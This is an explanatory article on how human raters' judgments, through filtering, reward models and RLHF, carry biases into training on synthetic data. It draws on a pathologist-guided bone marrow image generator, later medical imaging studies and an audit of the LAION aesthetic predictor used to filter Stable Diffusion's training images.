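# How Human Labelers Introduce Bias When They Judge Synthetic Training Data

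## Why synthetic data is made and where human judgment enters

Synthetic data is training material produced by a model rather than recorded from the world. Examples include artificial X-rays and chatbot answers that developers use for training. In *Lecture 7* of a course on training language models, Lambert defines it broadly to include anything "generated in some part from another AI model". Developers use synthetic data when recorded data is scarce, expensive or hard to share. Generators also produce a lot of data that is unfit for training, and in many projects human raters decide what to keep. These raters may be pathologists, paid annotators or volunteers choosing the nicer of two pictures. A model that learns from their choices can pick up their habits and blind spots along with their expertise.

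### Why recorded data runs short

Rare breast cancers are a medical example of scarce training data. *An evidence informed framework for artificial intelligence in rare breast cancers* (Alshreef, 2026) uses the common threshold for a rare cancer, fewer than 6 new cases per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, a region of a million people would have fewer than 60 new patients a year with any one such cancer, and rare breast cancers include several diseases with different biology. An image model can extract thousands of features from each scan, so a model trained on a few dozen patients may simply fit their quirks.

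Pooling cases from many hospitals would help, but privacy rules restrict sharing, records sit in separate systems, and a specialist has to label each image. Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, name these same obstacles in a review of 160 medical-imaging studies. A synthetic image can in principle get around them, since it can look realistic without depicting any actual patient. The gains so far are modest. Adding synthetic images to real ones raised diagnostic accuracy by a median of 4.3%, and recall, the share of true cases that a model finds, by 5.3%. Training on synthetic images alone generally made models worse. (The reviewers rated only 60 of the 160 studies as having a low risk of bias, so these medians are rough.)

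Language models face a shortage of text because they train on so much of it. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and forecast that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. More recent work treats the shortage as already under way. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) attributes it to training compute growing exponentially while web data grows roughly linearly. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) work from a projection that the next generation of models will need about ten times as much text as is available. Developers can train on the same text again, but the benefit fades after about four passes.

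A common way to generate more training text is to have a model rewrite a web page as, say, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, estimated how much of a training set should consist of rewrites. For general web text, the best share rose from under 10% at their smallest computing budget to 32% at the largest. For mathematics and code it reached 100%, probably because the rewriting model had trained on better mathematics and code than the web pages contained. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports gains at every synthetic share from 10% to 90%, with a peak between 60% and 80%, but still finds original web text essential for common sense and variety of language. *It's All Training* (2026) uses a fully synthetic corpus, though it was generated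 from 50,000 Wikipedia articles that people wrote.

Training a chatbot requires examples of good answers as well as raw text, and experts who can write those examples are expensive. One developer who spoke to Kapania, Ballard and colleagues for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) generated expert-level mathematics and science problems to avoid recruiting mathematicians and scientists. Another said cybersecurity experts spent up to 45 minutes producing a single test conversation.

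Models now do most of this writing. Manning's textbook chapter *Synthetic Data* says that synthetic answers have largely replaced human-written ones for teaching models to follow instructions, though people remain important for the hardest problems and for establishing correct answers. Companies still pay many people to make training data. The start-up Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than US$4 million a day, or roughly $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Much of the human work is now judging what models wrote. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, describe lawyers, doctors and PhD holders grading answers that models generate. Annualized revenue from AI training at Handshake, one of the firms that hires them, has risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion.

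Judging is cheaper than writing, but Lambert estimates that one human preference judgment still costs $1 to $10 or more, against less than a cent for one from an AI model. Even a small amount of human-written data seems to help. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) swapped human examples for synthetic ones in eight fact-checking and question-answering datasets. Accuracy fell only slightly when they replaced up to 90% of the human examples, but it fell a lot when they replaced the rest. Including just 125 human examples in a set of 5,000 reliably helped. They mainly used GPT-3.5 to generate the synthetic examples, and newer models have long since overtaken it, so the size of that drop is probably out of date.

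### How generators work and why some output must go

Of the 160 medical studies in the review, 119 used generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another classifies images as real or generated. Training pushes the first network toward images that the second misclassifies. Another 28 studies used diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from images and create a new image by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step.

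To make synthetic text, developers usually instruct an existing model. Of the 19 developers whom Kapania and colleagues interviewed, some kept tight control by asking for paraphrases of hand-picked examples or giving the model a template to fill in. Others gave it more freedom by asking it to write as an imagined person with a certain background, which brings more variety but also more low-quality text. The amount that the model invents also varies. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a language model report, distinguishes "semi-synthetic" data, such as corrected solutions to existing problems, from tasks and solutions that a model wrote from scratch. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training corpus too large for anyone to read through, at about 10.6 trillion tokens, that includes generated code reviews, explanations and translations between programming languages.

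Synthetic data can go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. One of the interviewed developers wanted test prompts reflecting various social stereotypes and found that "all the responses were about tacos" because a single example mentioning Mexican food had slipped into the instructions. In medicine the faults are harder to spot. Alshreef warns that a generator trained on few cases may reproduce the signature of a particular scanner, or a staining artifact, instead of the disease. The image can look realistic and still get the edge of the tumor wrong. A model that rewrites text may add things that the source never contained. Yu and Xiong train their generator with an explicit reward for staying faithful to the original document. A longer-term worry is that models repeatedly retrained on unfiltered output lose variety.

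Software can catch some of these faults. It can delete duplicates, run generated code to see whether it works, and check arithmetic against known results. It is much less useful for judging whether a synthetic tumor looks like a tumor, or whether an answer is good advice. For these judgments, developers have traditionally relied on people, and increasingly on AI judges as well. The checking is often casual. "Eyeballing" was the most common method among the developers Kapania and colleagues spoke to, and they admitted that it was hard to keep consistent across team members. One developer who worked on medical images brought in a resident doctor to assess realism. Another said that people didn't want to do the validation, because everything was urgent.

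Published research documents human judgment better, but still leaves gaps. Of the 160 imaging studies, 50 used human readers, and Folguera-Profitós and colleagues found that most of those 50 left out relevant details of how the reading was done. Without knowing who judged and what they were asked, nobody can work out what an "acceptable" label meant.

### Forms of judgment and routes into training

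Raters can give their opinion in three forms. An accept/reject label is a yes or no about one item. It is quick, but each rater has to decide privately how bad an item must be to reject it. A numerical score, say from 1 to 5 for realism, captures degrees, but one rater's 4 may be another's 3. In a pairwise comparison, raters only pick the better of two items, so they don't need a common scale, but their choice can't show that both items are terrible.

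The wording of the question matters at least as much as the form of the answer. In the imaging studies, the most frequent task was to tell real images from synthetic ones. Other readers rated realism, made a diagnosis or judged clinical plausibility. These tasks assess different qualities, so a developer who keeps the images that fool a radiologist has selected images that look real but may not teach a model to recognize disease.

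Human judgments can enter training in several ways. The simplest is filtering, in which raters review the generated items and the developer keeps the ones they accept for training. Filtering affects only items that a person has looked at.

Choosing the best of several answers is a little more demanding. The generator produces, for example, eight answers to the same question, and the developer keeps only the top-rated one. Training on the answers chosen this way is known as rejection sampling. The developer discards the other seven even if all of them were acceptable, so small differences in taste matter more than in a filter with a low bar.

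Raters' judgments reach furthest when they are used to train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict those judgments. After training on some thousands of comparisons, it can score millions of items that no person has seen. A developer can use the scores to select data for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set) or to drive reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the subject of Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In outline, RLHF starts with a model that can already follow instructions. Raters compare its answers, and a reward model learns from the comparisons. Then the first model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. At this stage, the raters influence training only through the reward model's predictions of their judgments.

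### From votes to scores

To turn pairwise comparisons into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each item a number r and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring item A to item B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Training a reward model means adjusting its scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made.

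Suppose that 55 of 100 raters prefer A and 45 prefer B. Solving the formula for the difference gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(55/45), or about 0.20. This small difference accurately reflects that the raters were close to indifferent. Its effect depends on how the developer uses the score.

Suppose two answers, A and B, are equally good, but raters prefer A 55% of the time because it opens by restating the question. If the reward model learns this preference as a bonus of 0.20 and the developer always keeps the higher-scoring answer, A is kept every time, so a 55% preference among people becomes a 100% preference in the training data. RLHF usually amplifies the preference less, because it includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the standard version, the ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β sets the strength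 of the penalty. If A and B began equally likely, they end up at 55:45 with β = 1, matching the raters' preference, and at about 88:12 with a weaker penalty of β = 0.1.

The Bradley-Terry formula also loses the distinction between indifference and firm disagreement. A 55:45 split may mean that every rater was nearly indifferent, or that 55 raters firmly preferred A and 45 firmly preferred B. The formula gives a score difference of 0.20 in both cases, because it has a single score per item and treats disagreement as chance.

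### Noise, rater bias and a biased generator

Noise is rating error that points in no consistent direction. Suppose each rater independently has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting an unusual but valid synthetic image, through haste or inattention. With three raters, the majority will be wrong about 22% of the time. With a thousand, about 700 will accept the image, give or take 15, and the chance of a wrong majority is effectively zero.

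Now suppose that all thousand raters learned from the same textbook, which never showed this variant, and all of them wrongly reject the image. This is rater bias, a consistent tendency to judge by something other than the quality the developer wanted to measure. Here the raters are judging familiarity instead of validity. Adding more raters with the same bias doesn't help, and it can make the result worse. If each rater has a 70% chance of rejecting the image, a single rater would accept it three times in ten, but a majority vote of a thousand would almost never accept it. Agreement between raters doesn't offer much reassurance either, because a shared bias also produces high agreement.

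According to a rule of thumb that Lambert repeats from debates about replacing raters with AI models, human data is "high-noise, low-bias" and AI-generated preference data is the reverse. That comparison may well be right, but human data still has some bias. This matters most in large datasets, because the noise averages out as ratings accumulate while the bias remains.

The generator can be biased before any rater sees its output. Kapania and colleagues heard from many developers that synthetic data depicted small populations poorly. The following made-up figures show how generator bias can resemble rater bias. In each case the generator produces 1,000 valid images, and in the real world one in ten would be of an unusual type.

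| Case | Generated: typical / unusual | Kept: typical / unusual | Unusual share of kept images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters reject 10% of everything at random | 900 / 100 | 810 / 90 | 10% |
| Raters reject 10% of typical and 60% of unusual images | 900 / 100 | 810 / 40 | 4.7% |
| Generator makes too few unusual images; raters reject 10% at random | 950 / 50 | 855 / 45 | 5% |

Random rejection wastes some images but does not change the mix. The other two cases produce nearly the same lopsided training set but need different fixes. Better instructions would help if the raters caused the imbalance, but not if the generator did, since raters cannot accept images that were never made. To tell these two cases apart, a developer would need to keep the rejected images as well as the final set and compare the mix before and after rating.

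The table assumes that every image is valid, but real generators often draw rare things badly because they were trained on so few examples. If raters reject 60% of the unusual images, they may be biased against unusual images or correctly rejecting bad ones. To find out, the developer needs items whose correct answer is already known, such as real photographs of confirmed unusual cases mixed in with the synthetic images. If the raters reject those too, poor image generation can't explain those rejections.

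## A pathologist sorts synthetic bone marrow cells

Doctors diagnose leukemia and other blood cancers partly by identifying and counting the types of cell in a bone marrow sample. In *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback*, Sun, Butte and colleagues (2023) trained a model to generate images of these cells, and a pathologist flagged images that looked biologically wrong. The researchers knew of no earlier medical image generator that had learned from expert feedback. The images are tiny by current standards, at 64 by 64 pixels, but few later projects make it so easy to trace a rater's decisions through to the trained model.

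### Seven criteria and one flag

Sun and colleagues started with 2,048 real images from one academic medical center, 128 for each of 16 cell types, including red blood cells and neutrophils (a common kind of white blood cell) at several stages of maturity. They trained a diffusion model to draw a cell of any requested type, then generated 3,936 images with it.

The pathologist checked each image against seven criteria: cell size, the shape and size of the nucleus, the ratio of nucleus to cytoplasm (the material around it), the color and consistency of the cytoplasm, the pattern of the chromatin (the DNA and protein in the nucleus), inclusions, and granules. The correct appearance depends on the cell type. For example, a "band" neutrophil has a horseshoe-shaped nucleus, while a "segmented" neutrophil has a nucleus with several lobes.

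The pathologist flagged an image as implausible if it violated even one criterion. To save the pathologist's time, Sun and colleagues recorded only this flag, not the reason. A cell with an impossible nucleus and a cell of a slightly odd color therefore got the same label, and nobody can count how many images failed on color alone.

The pathologist rejected most of the images. The rejection rate ranged from 45% for one type of nearly mature red cell to 86% for basophils, a rare white blood cell.

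### From flags to a new generator

The reward model was trained to predict the pathologist's flag from an image and its declared cell type. An existing network condensed each image into a list of numbers, and a smaller network made the prediction from those numbers and the cell type. Sun and colleagues also trained it on real images with randomly assigned cell types, which they labeled plausible if the assigned type was correct and implausible otherwise. With 16 types, about one in 16 of these images would be labeled plausible. The real images trained the reward model to detect well-drawn cells of the wrong type, in addition to the badly drawn cells it learned to detect from the pathologist's flags.

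The last step was reward-weighted fine-tuning, which trains the generator on its own images but makes some count more than others. It minimizes this loss:

L = E_synthetic[−w(x, c) · log p(x | c)] + λ · E_real[−log p(x | c)]

In this formula, p(x | c) is the probability that the generator produces image x when asked for cell type c, w is the weight the reward model gives the image, and λ sets how much the real images count. E is an average over the synthetic or the real images. Because −log p shrinks as p grows, training reduces the loss mainly by making heavily weighted images more probable. An image with a weight of 0.9 adds nine times as much to the loss as an equally probable image with a weight of 0.1.

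The formula in the paper contains a slip. Sun and colleagues code an implausible image as 1 and a plausible one as 0, train the reward model to predict that number, and use the prediction as the weight. Taken literally, this would train the generator to produce more of the images the pathologist rejected. The weight should be one minus the prediction, which is the predicted plausibility. The slip is probably only in the notation, since their appendix describes the output as a plausibility score and the images did improve.

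If λ were zero and the fit were perfect, each image's new probability would be its old probability multiplied by w, rescaled so that the total is 1. An image with a weight of zero would never be generated. The second term of the loss limits the damage by continuing to train the generator on real cells, whatever the reward model predicts.

### What improved

For the final test, an expert rated 400 images from the original generator and 400 from the fine-tuned one, with 25 per cell type in each set. The share the expert judged plausible rose from 0.21 to 0.75. For basophils, it rose from 0.16 to 1.00, but for monocytes, another white blood cell, it reached only 0.40.

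Sun and colleagues also trained classifiers on synthetic images to identify cell types, then tested them on 512 held-out real images. The table gives each classifier's F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of its identifications that are correct with the share of cells of each type that it finds. The other columns describe the synthetic images. Precision is the share that fall close to real images, while recall and coverage both estimate how much of the variety in the real images the synthetic set captures.

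| Training images | Classifier F1 | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no feedback | 60.33 | 68.06 | 52.00 | 56.98 |
| Synthetic, automatic feedback | 63.47 | 74.80 | 43.90 | 61.33 |
| Synthetic, pathologist feedback | 75.80 | 81.01 | 56.74 | 84.57 |
| Real | 79.03 | – | – | – |

The pathologist's feedback closed about 83% of the gap in F1 between synthetic and real training data. Part of this gain came from the relabeled real images used to train the reward model. With the pathologist's flags alone, F1 reached 71.80, closing 61% of the gap. Even a tenth of the flags, roughly 400 images, made a significant difference.

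Recall and coverage both rose, even though a picky rater could have narrowed the range of images. Much of the original generator's output was malformed cells, and fine-tuning seems to have shifted it toward the variety found in real ones. Recall fell when the feedback came from a classifier that checked whether each image matched its cell type. Perhaps the classifier favored the most easily recognized examples of each type, though Sun and colleagues did not test this.

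The pathologist could also teach the generator distinctions missing from the original labels. The real dataset grouped band and segmented neutrophils together, although a high share of band cells can indicate acute infection. After the pathologist sorted synthetic neutrophils into the two groups, the generator learned to produce each on request. A generator could learn a rater's mistaken distinction in the same way.

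### A stricter second rating

The rise in plausibility is weaker evidence than the rise in F1. Sun and colleagues say that in the final test "the human evaluator emulates the reward function", so the rise shows that the model learned the pathologist's preferences, and it would have looked just as good if those preferences had been unusual. The classifier test is more independent, because no one rated the 512 real images for plausibility.

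The pass rates also differed between the two rounds of rating. During feedback, the pathologist passed 1,484 of the 3,936 images, or 38%. In the final test, images from the same generator, before any fine-tuning, passed only 21% of the time. With samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 percentage points, and this gap is 17 points.

A single rater may have become stricter, or a different rater may have done the second round. Seeing the old images alongside better ones could also have made them look worse. A uniformly stricter standard doesn't fit the figures very well, since the pass rate fell for 11 cell types but held steady or rose slightly for the other five. The largest drop was for myelocytes, an immature form of neutrophil, from 51% to 8%. That drop is too large to be due to chance, even with only 25 images per type. Whoever rated the images the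 second time seems to have had a different idea of what some cells should look like.

If a different pathologist did the later rating, the plausibility result is more convincing, because a generator trained on one expert's flags would have satisfied another, stricter expert. Asking the first pathologist to rate some images again would have helped settle the matter.

### How valid but unusual cells could disappear

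Sun and colleagues quote some of the pathologist's reasons for rejecting images, such as "Darker than expected" and "Not red enough to be recognized as ER6", their code for a mature red blood cell. Both notes compare the image with what the pathologist expected. But color depends on the slide as well as the cell, and the real slides varied in stain intensity, preparation and age, so a valid cell can easily be darker than usual.

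Suppose that 10% of the generator's images of some cell type are valid but unusually dark, and that the pathologist rejects most of them. The reward model learns to give dark cells a weight of 0.2 and typical cells a weight of 0.8. Without the real-data term, the dark cells' share after fine-tuning would be:

(0.10 × 0.2) / (0.10 × 0.2 + 0.90 × 0.8) = 2.7%

One round removes most of the dark cells, although every remaining image may be good. If dark cells also make up 10% of the real images and λ is 1, the real-data term brings their share back up to about 7%. If they are rare among the real images too, the term hardly helps.

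That second possibility is a concern here. Sun and colleagues drew their real images from slides chosen for normal morphology, so abnormal cells were probably scarce before the pathologist began sorting. The test images came from the same source, so a generator that stopped making abnormal cells could still score well on F1, recall and coverage.

None of this shows that the pathologist rejected valid cells. The jump in F1 suggests that most rejections were correct, since throwing out good images at random would not have improved the classifier so much. But the pathologist rated only synthetic images, so nobody knows how often this rater would reject real cells, including unusual ones.

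### Later clinical systems

Experts on such projects had often only assessed or filtered finished images, as *Doctor Approved* (2025) notes of work on skin disease. Several later systems have followed Sun and colleagues in building clinical judgment into training.

MINIM generates eye scans, chest X-rays and other medical images from text descriptions. *Generating synthetic medical data improves clinical applications* explains that clinicians give each image a single score from 1 to 3 for both its quality and how well it matches the text, and that these scores serve as the reward for further training. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Image Generation* (Chen and Ng, 2025) reports that 91% of the generated retinal scans received the top score after this training. This figure has the same limitation as the rise to 0.75 in the bone marrow experiment, since it measures how well the model satisfies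 clinicians' standards.

Chen and Ng also report that accuracy in diagnosing chest CT scans rose from 0.58 to 0.79 with a mix of real and synthetic training images, but this doesn't show how much the clinicians' scores contributed. More relevantly, adding synthetic scans that clinicians had selected improved diagnosis of conditions the model had handled badly, such as retinal vasculitis, an inflammation of blood vessels in the eye. Expert selection can evidently help with a neglected condition, at least when the experts are looking for that condition.

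*CRAFT* (Chung, El Darzi and colleagues, 2026) removes the human rater from training. One AI model writes a detailed description of each real image and a checklist of visual features for each disease. A second model scores generated images partly on how well they match these. This is much cheaper than asking a pathologist, but the typical case can still become the standard. The checklist for a disease is the same for every image and lists required features such as shape, texture and color, so a valid case that lacks them will score lower.

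People were involved only in checking the result. Two physicians, who did not know which method had made which image, ranked synthetic chest X-rays for 100 cases and put CRAFT's first in 67% of them. Yet CRAFT's X-rays were hardly any better for training. A chest X-ray classifier that Chung and colleagues trained partly on them reached 57.0% accuracy, against 56.6% with the best competing method. The gain on breast tissue slides was larger, from 79.5% to 83.8%, but the physicians did not rate those.

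In *FairGen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried directly to keep raters from rejecting unusual cases. They point out that psoriasis on darker skin often looks grayish or violet instead of salmon pink, so a rater who expects pink could reject a valid image. In FairGen, physicians see two generated images and a prompt that names a patient group and a disease, and they choose the image that fits the prompt better. The model then trains on their choices. Naming the group helps physicians judge the images against how the disease looks in those patients.

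The bias toward textbook cases remains. For the prompt "Age above 75, Demented", physicians preferred brain scans with a shrunken cortex and widened grooves, and rejected images that lacked these signs. Some people with dementia show little visible shrinkage, especially early on, so a generator trained on these choices may underrepresent them.

FairGen made skin-disease classifiers fairer. Demographic parity, one measure of the gap between skin-tone groups, fell from 18.22 to 4.51. But Li and colleagues also resampled the training data, added a loss term to encourage diversity and reweighted the classifier's training, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the physicians' choices.

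In a separate blinded test with 20 pairs for each type of image, experts compared generated images with real ones from patients with the disease. They thought the generated image showed the disease better in 85% of skin pairs, 55% of chest X-ray pairs and 25% of brain scan pairs. With only 20 pairs, 55% can't be distinguished from chance. The high score for skin images isn't necessarily a good sign, because real cases are often unclear and a generator whose images show the disease better may be exaggerating it.

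### What a judgment of realism is worth

In many studies, experts have the simpler task of judging whether an image is real. In *Expert Validation of Synthetic Cervical Spine Radiographs* (Barr, Karmur and colleagues, 2025), eight specialists viewed sets of four neck X-rays, one real and three synthetic. They picked the real one 29.0% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

But they saw the images only after Barr and colleagues had removed those with impossible anatomy, such as a windpipe behind the spine. The same screen cut a larger set, meant for public release, from 27,000 images to 20,063, so about a quarter of the output was visibly wrong. The near-chance result therefore reflects both the generator and the human screening. Barr and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether the remaining images show diseased anatomy as often as real X-rays do.

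Experts can sometimes identify synthetic images, even curated ones. Sodmann, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing realism of artificial intelligence-generated colorectal polyp images*, asked 53 endoscopists to sort 20 real and 20 synthetic images of polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The endoscopists were right 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some said they had relied on blur and reflections from the bowel lining. These cues help to identify a synthetic image but are of little use in judging whether the polyp is medically accurate.

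Conversely, an image can pass as real while showing the disease badly. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated X-rays of four chest conditions with general-purpose image models from OpenAI and Google. Four radiologists caught only 45.0% of the synthetic images but correctly accepted 92.4% of the real ones. They caught 56.1% of the synthetic images when the models worked from text alone, but only 34.0% when the models also had a healthy person's X-ray to alter.

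The OpenAI model's altered images stayed closer to the healthy originals, and radiologists detected them less often. A model might therefore make its images more convincing by changing very little and leaving out most of the disease, though the study did not test this. If a developer then kept the images that radiologists accepted as real, the training set could end up with many nearly healthy chests labeled as pneumonia.

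Asking whether an image is plausible rather than realistic brings the rater closer to the medical question, but it also invites expectations about the patient. *Technically Plausible but Clinically Misleading* (Maglalang Israel, Gedde and Fernandez-Quilez, 2026) compared synthetic prostate scans from two models. One model used the patient's age and level of PSA, a blood marker linked to prostate cancer, and the other used no patient information. A radiologist judged the personalized scan more plausible in 76% of 50 cases, but also more likely to mislead in 36%. Age and PSA level cannot show where a tumor is, yet some personalized scans contained specific spots that looked meaningful. This was a pilot with one radiologist, so the percentages are rough. Still, a developer who kept only the more plausible scan from each pair would have kept some of those misleading spots.

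*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, a review by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), separates three levels of quality: accuracy of the pixels, realism of the features, and usefulness for a clinical task. Judgments of realism mostly address the second level, and they are useful for catching gross errors like the misplaced windpipes. To find out whether the images are good training data, a developer needs to train a model on them and test it on real patients, including patients with unusual forms of the disease.

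Rating images one at a time also cannot show what is missing from the set. Sodmann and colleagues' generator cannot reliably produce rare types of polyp, such as lateral spreading tumors. Even if every image it made passed as real, a model trained on those images might get no examples of these tumors.

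## Volunteers rate generated images, and their taste becomes a filter

The volunteers who rated AI-generated pictures for Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC), a public dataset, scored each one from 1 to 10 for how much they liked it, without any criteria like the seven that the pathologist applied in the bone marrow experiment. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets, used their scores to help train a model called the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. That model then selected the web images used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. The volunteers' ratings of synthetic images therefore helped decide which web images, most of them real, stayed in a training set.

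### One rating per image

John David Pressman, then a researcher at Stability AI, collected the Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) dataset in 2022 with a Discord bot. Volunteers typed prompts, the bot generated images, and volunteers scored them. Writing as JD-P in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot*, Pressman says the ratings are for training models that guide generated images toward human preferences.

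Biderman's summary, *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*, reports that the dataset holds over 238,000 images and 176,000 ratings. *The Algorithmic Gaze* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the predictor, counts 146,372 images with ratings, so roughly 90,000 never got one. Only 294 people rated the images, and the 50 most active gave 87.4% of the scores, an average of about 3,100 each, compared with about 90 for each of the others.

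The median image has one rating and the mean is 1.2, so roughly four in five or more of the rated images have exactly one. A single rating doesn't show whether other people would agree. Suppose half of all viewers would give a surreal picture a 9 and the other half a 3. The dataset records a 9 or a 3, depending on who rated it. Across many similar pictures, a model trained on these scores learns to predict about 6, the same score it would learn for a style that everybody finds mildly pleasant. If a developer then keeps only images with a predicted score of 6.5 or more, the filter removes both styles, even though half the viewers would give the surreal pictures a 9.

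The most active raters also pull the average toward their own taste. Suppose those 50 would give fantasy castles an 8 and the other 244 would give them a 5. Castles would average about 5.5 if each person counted equally. If each rating counted equally instead, and castles drew the same mix of raters as other images, they would average about 7.6, well above the cut-off.

Pressman disclosed this in the dataset's documentation. Buschek and Thorp's *Models All The Way Down* quotes it as saying that the tastes of a "handful of users" dominate the dataset. It also describes the raters as mostly Western, educated and enthusiastic about AI, with tastes that lean toward fantasy and the "nerdy" and "esoteric". The volunteers also wrote the prompts, so they influenced both which subjects appeared and how those subjects scored.

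### From an embedding to a score

The predictor does not work on pixels directly. First CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, turns the picture into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Pictures that CLIP treats as similar get similar lists. The predictor multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈

Here the x's are the embedding, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to bring the scores closer to the human ratings.

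A version of the code on GitFront passes the embedding through five layers, but these amount to one weighted sum because there is no nonlinear step between them. Multiplying by several grids of numbers in a row is the same as multiplying once by their product.

A weighted sum represents taste crudely. If one of the 768 numbers tracked haziness and had a negative weight, haze would lower the scores of a misty ink painting and a bad snapshot equally. The predictor could score the two differently only if CLIP's other numbers already distinguished them.

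### What the cut-offs kept

LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, made two versions, described in *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022). The first learned only from 5,000 SAC ratings. The second used many more SAC ratings, along with Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) and LAION-Logos. AVA is a research dataset of about 250,000 photos from the contest site dpchallenge.com and the votes they received there. LAION-Logos is a smaller set of logos that LAION volunteers had rated.

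Schuhmann ran the second version over the 2.37 billion images with English captions in LAION-5B, a collection of links to web images, and published subsets at several cut-offs.

| Minimum score | Images kept | Share of the 2.37 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

Raising the cut-off from 5 to 6 removes 98% of the images that had passed. The scale is also fairly arbitrary. The first predictor scored 326 million of the English-captioned images at 6 or higher, while the second scored only 12 million that high. In its notes on the first version, LAION justified a cut-off of 5 by looking at samples, writing that everything above it was "pretty clear[ly]" good.

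Stable Diffusion used the cut-off of 5. According to Hugging Face's model card, *Stable Diffusion*, the first checkpoint (a saved stage of training) used no aesthetic filter. The second was trained for another 515,000 steps on images scoring above 5, and all later version 1 checkpoints built on it with similarly filtered data. Buschek and Thorp report that Midjourney, another image generator, also used the subset scoring 5 and above.

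The filter removes a lot of junk. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes filtering a later dataset by aesthetic score, and finds that the score "generally correlates well with human perception". The lowest-scoring samples were drab or covered in text, and the highest looked like professional photographs and paintings. But this compares only the two ends of the scale, so it shows little about how the filter ranks good images.

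### An audit of the highest scores

To examine that ranking, Taylor and colleagues analyzed the captions of the 1.2 billion images that scored 4.5 or higher, then ran the predictor on 249,351 images from New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western art. They compared images above and below 6.5 because researchers often treat that score as a mark of high quality and fine-tune generators on the images above it. Stable Diffusion's filtered set was nearly a thousand times larger than that top subset, so the audit describes the images the predictor scores highest better than the images used to train Stable Diffusion.

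For captions they used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance. For a term t, it can be written as:

PMI = log( P(score ≥ 6.5 given t) / P(score ≥ 6.5) )

A value of zero means the term makes no difference. A positive value means images with the term reach 6.5 more often than average, and a negative value means they reach it less often.

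The museum counts illustrate PMI, with a department in place of a caption term. In European Paintings, 35 of 2,289 images (1.53%) scored at least 6.5, compared with 177 of 249,351 (0.071%) across the whole museum. The ratio of these rates is about 21.5, and its natural logarithm gives a PMI of 3.07. In Drawings and Prints, 13 of 60,889 images scored that high, which gives a ratio of 0.30 and a PMI of about −1.2.

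Taylor and colleagues found that images were more likely to reach 6.5 if their captions mentioned women, and less likely if they mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. Captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were also associated with a higher chance of reaching 6.5, and those mentioning Jews or Muslims with a lower one. Images captioned as showing Asian or African people were more likely to reach it than those captioned as showing Europeans. Taylor and colleagues suggest that this last result may reflect how captions are written, because people seldom mention that someone in a picture is white.

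The comparison starts from images that had already scored 4.5, so it can't show whom the filter removed at the first cut, which eliminated half of the English-captioned images.

In the museum data, the predictor gave higher scores to flat, realistic pictures. The last column below shows how many high scores each department would have had at the museum's average rate.

| Department | Median score | Images | Scored ≥ 6.5 | Expected |
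|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 5.73 | 2,289 | 35 | 2 |
| Photographs | 5.41 | 6,685 | 15 | 5 |
| Drawings and Prints | 5.06 | 60,889 | 13 | 43 |
| Asian Art | 4.93 | 30,597 | 60 | 22 |
| The American Wing | 4.86 | 12,292 | 49 | 9 |
| Africa, Ancient Americas, Oceania | 4.71 | 6,191 | 0 | 4 |
| Medieval Art | 4.70 | 6,887 | 0 | 5 |
| Islamic Art | 4.56 | 13,054 | 0 | 9 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 4.30 | 30,011 | 0 | 21 |

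Almost all of the 177 top images were oil paintings (72), Japanese woodblock prints (60), watercolors (26) or photographs (15). Two Japanese printmakers known for landscapes, Hokusai and Hiroshige, accounted for 55 of them.

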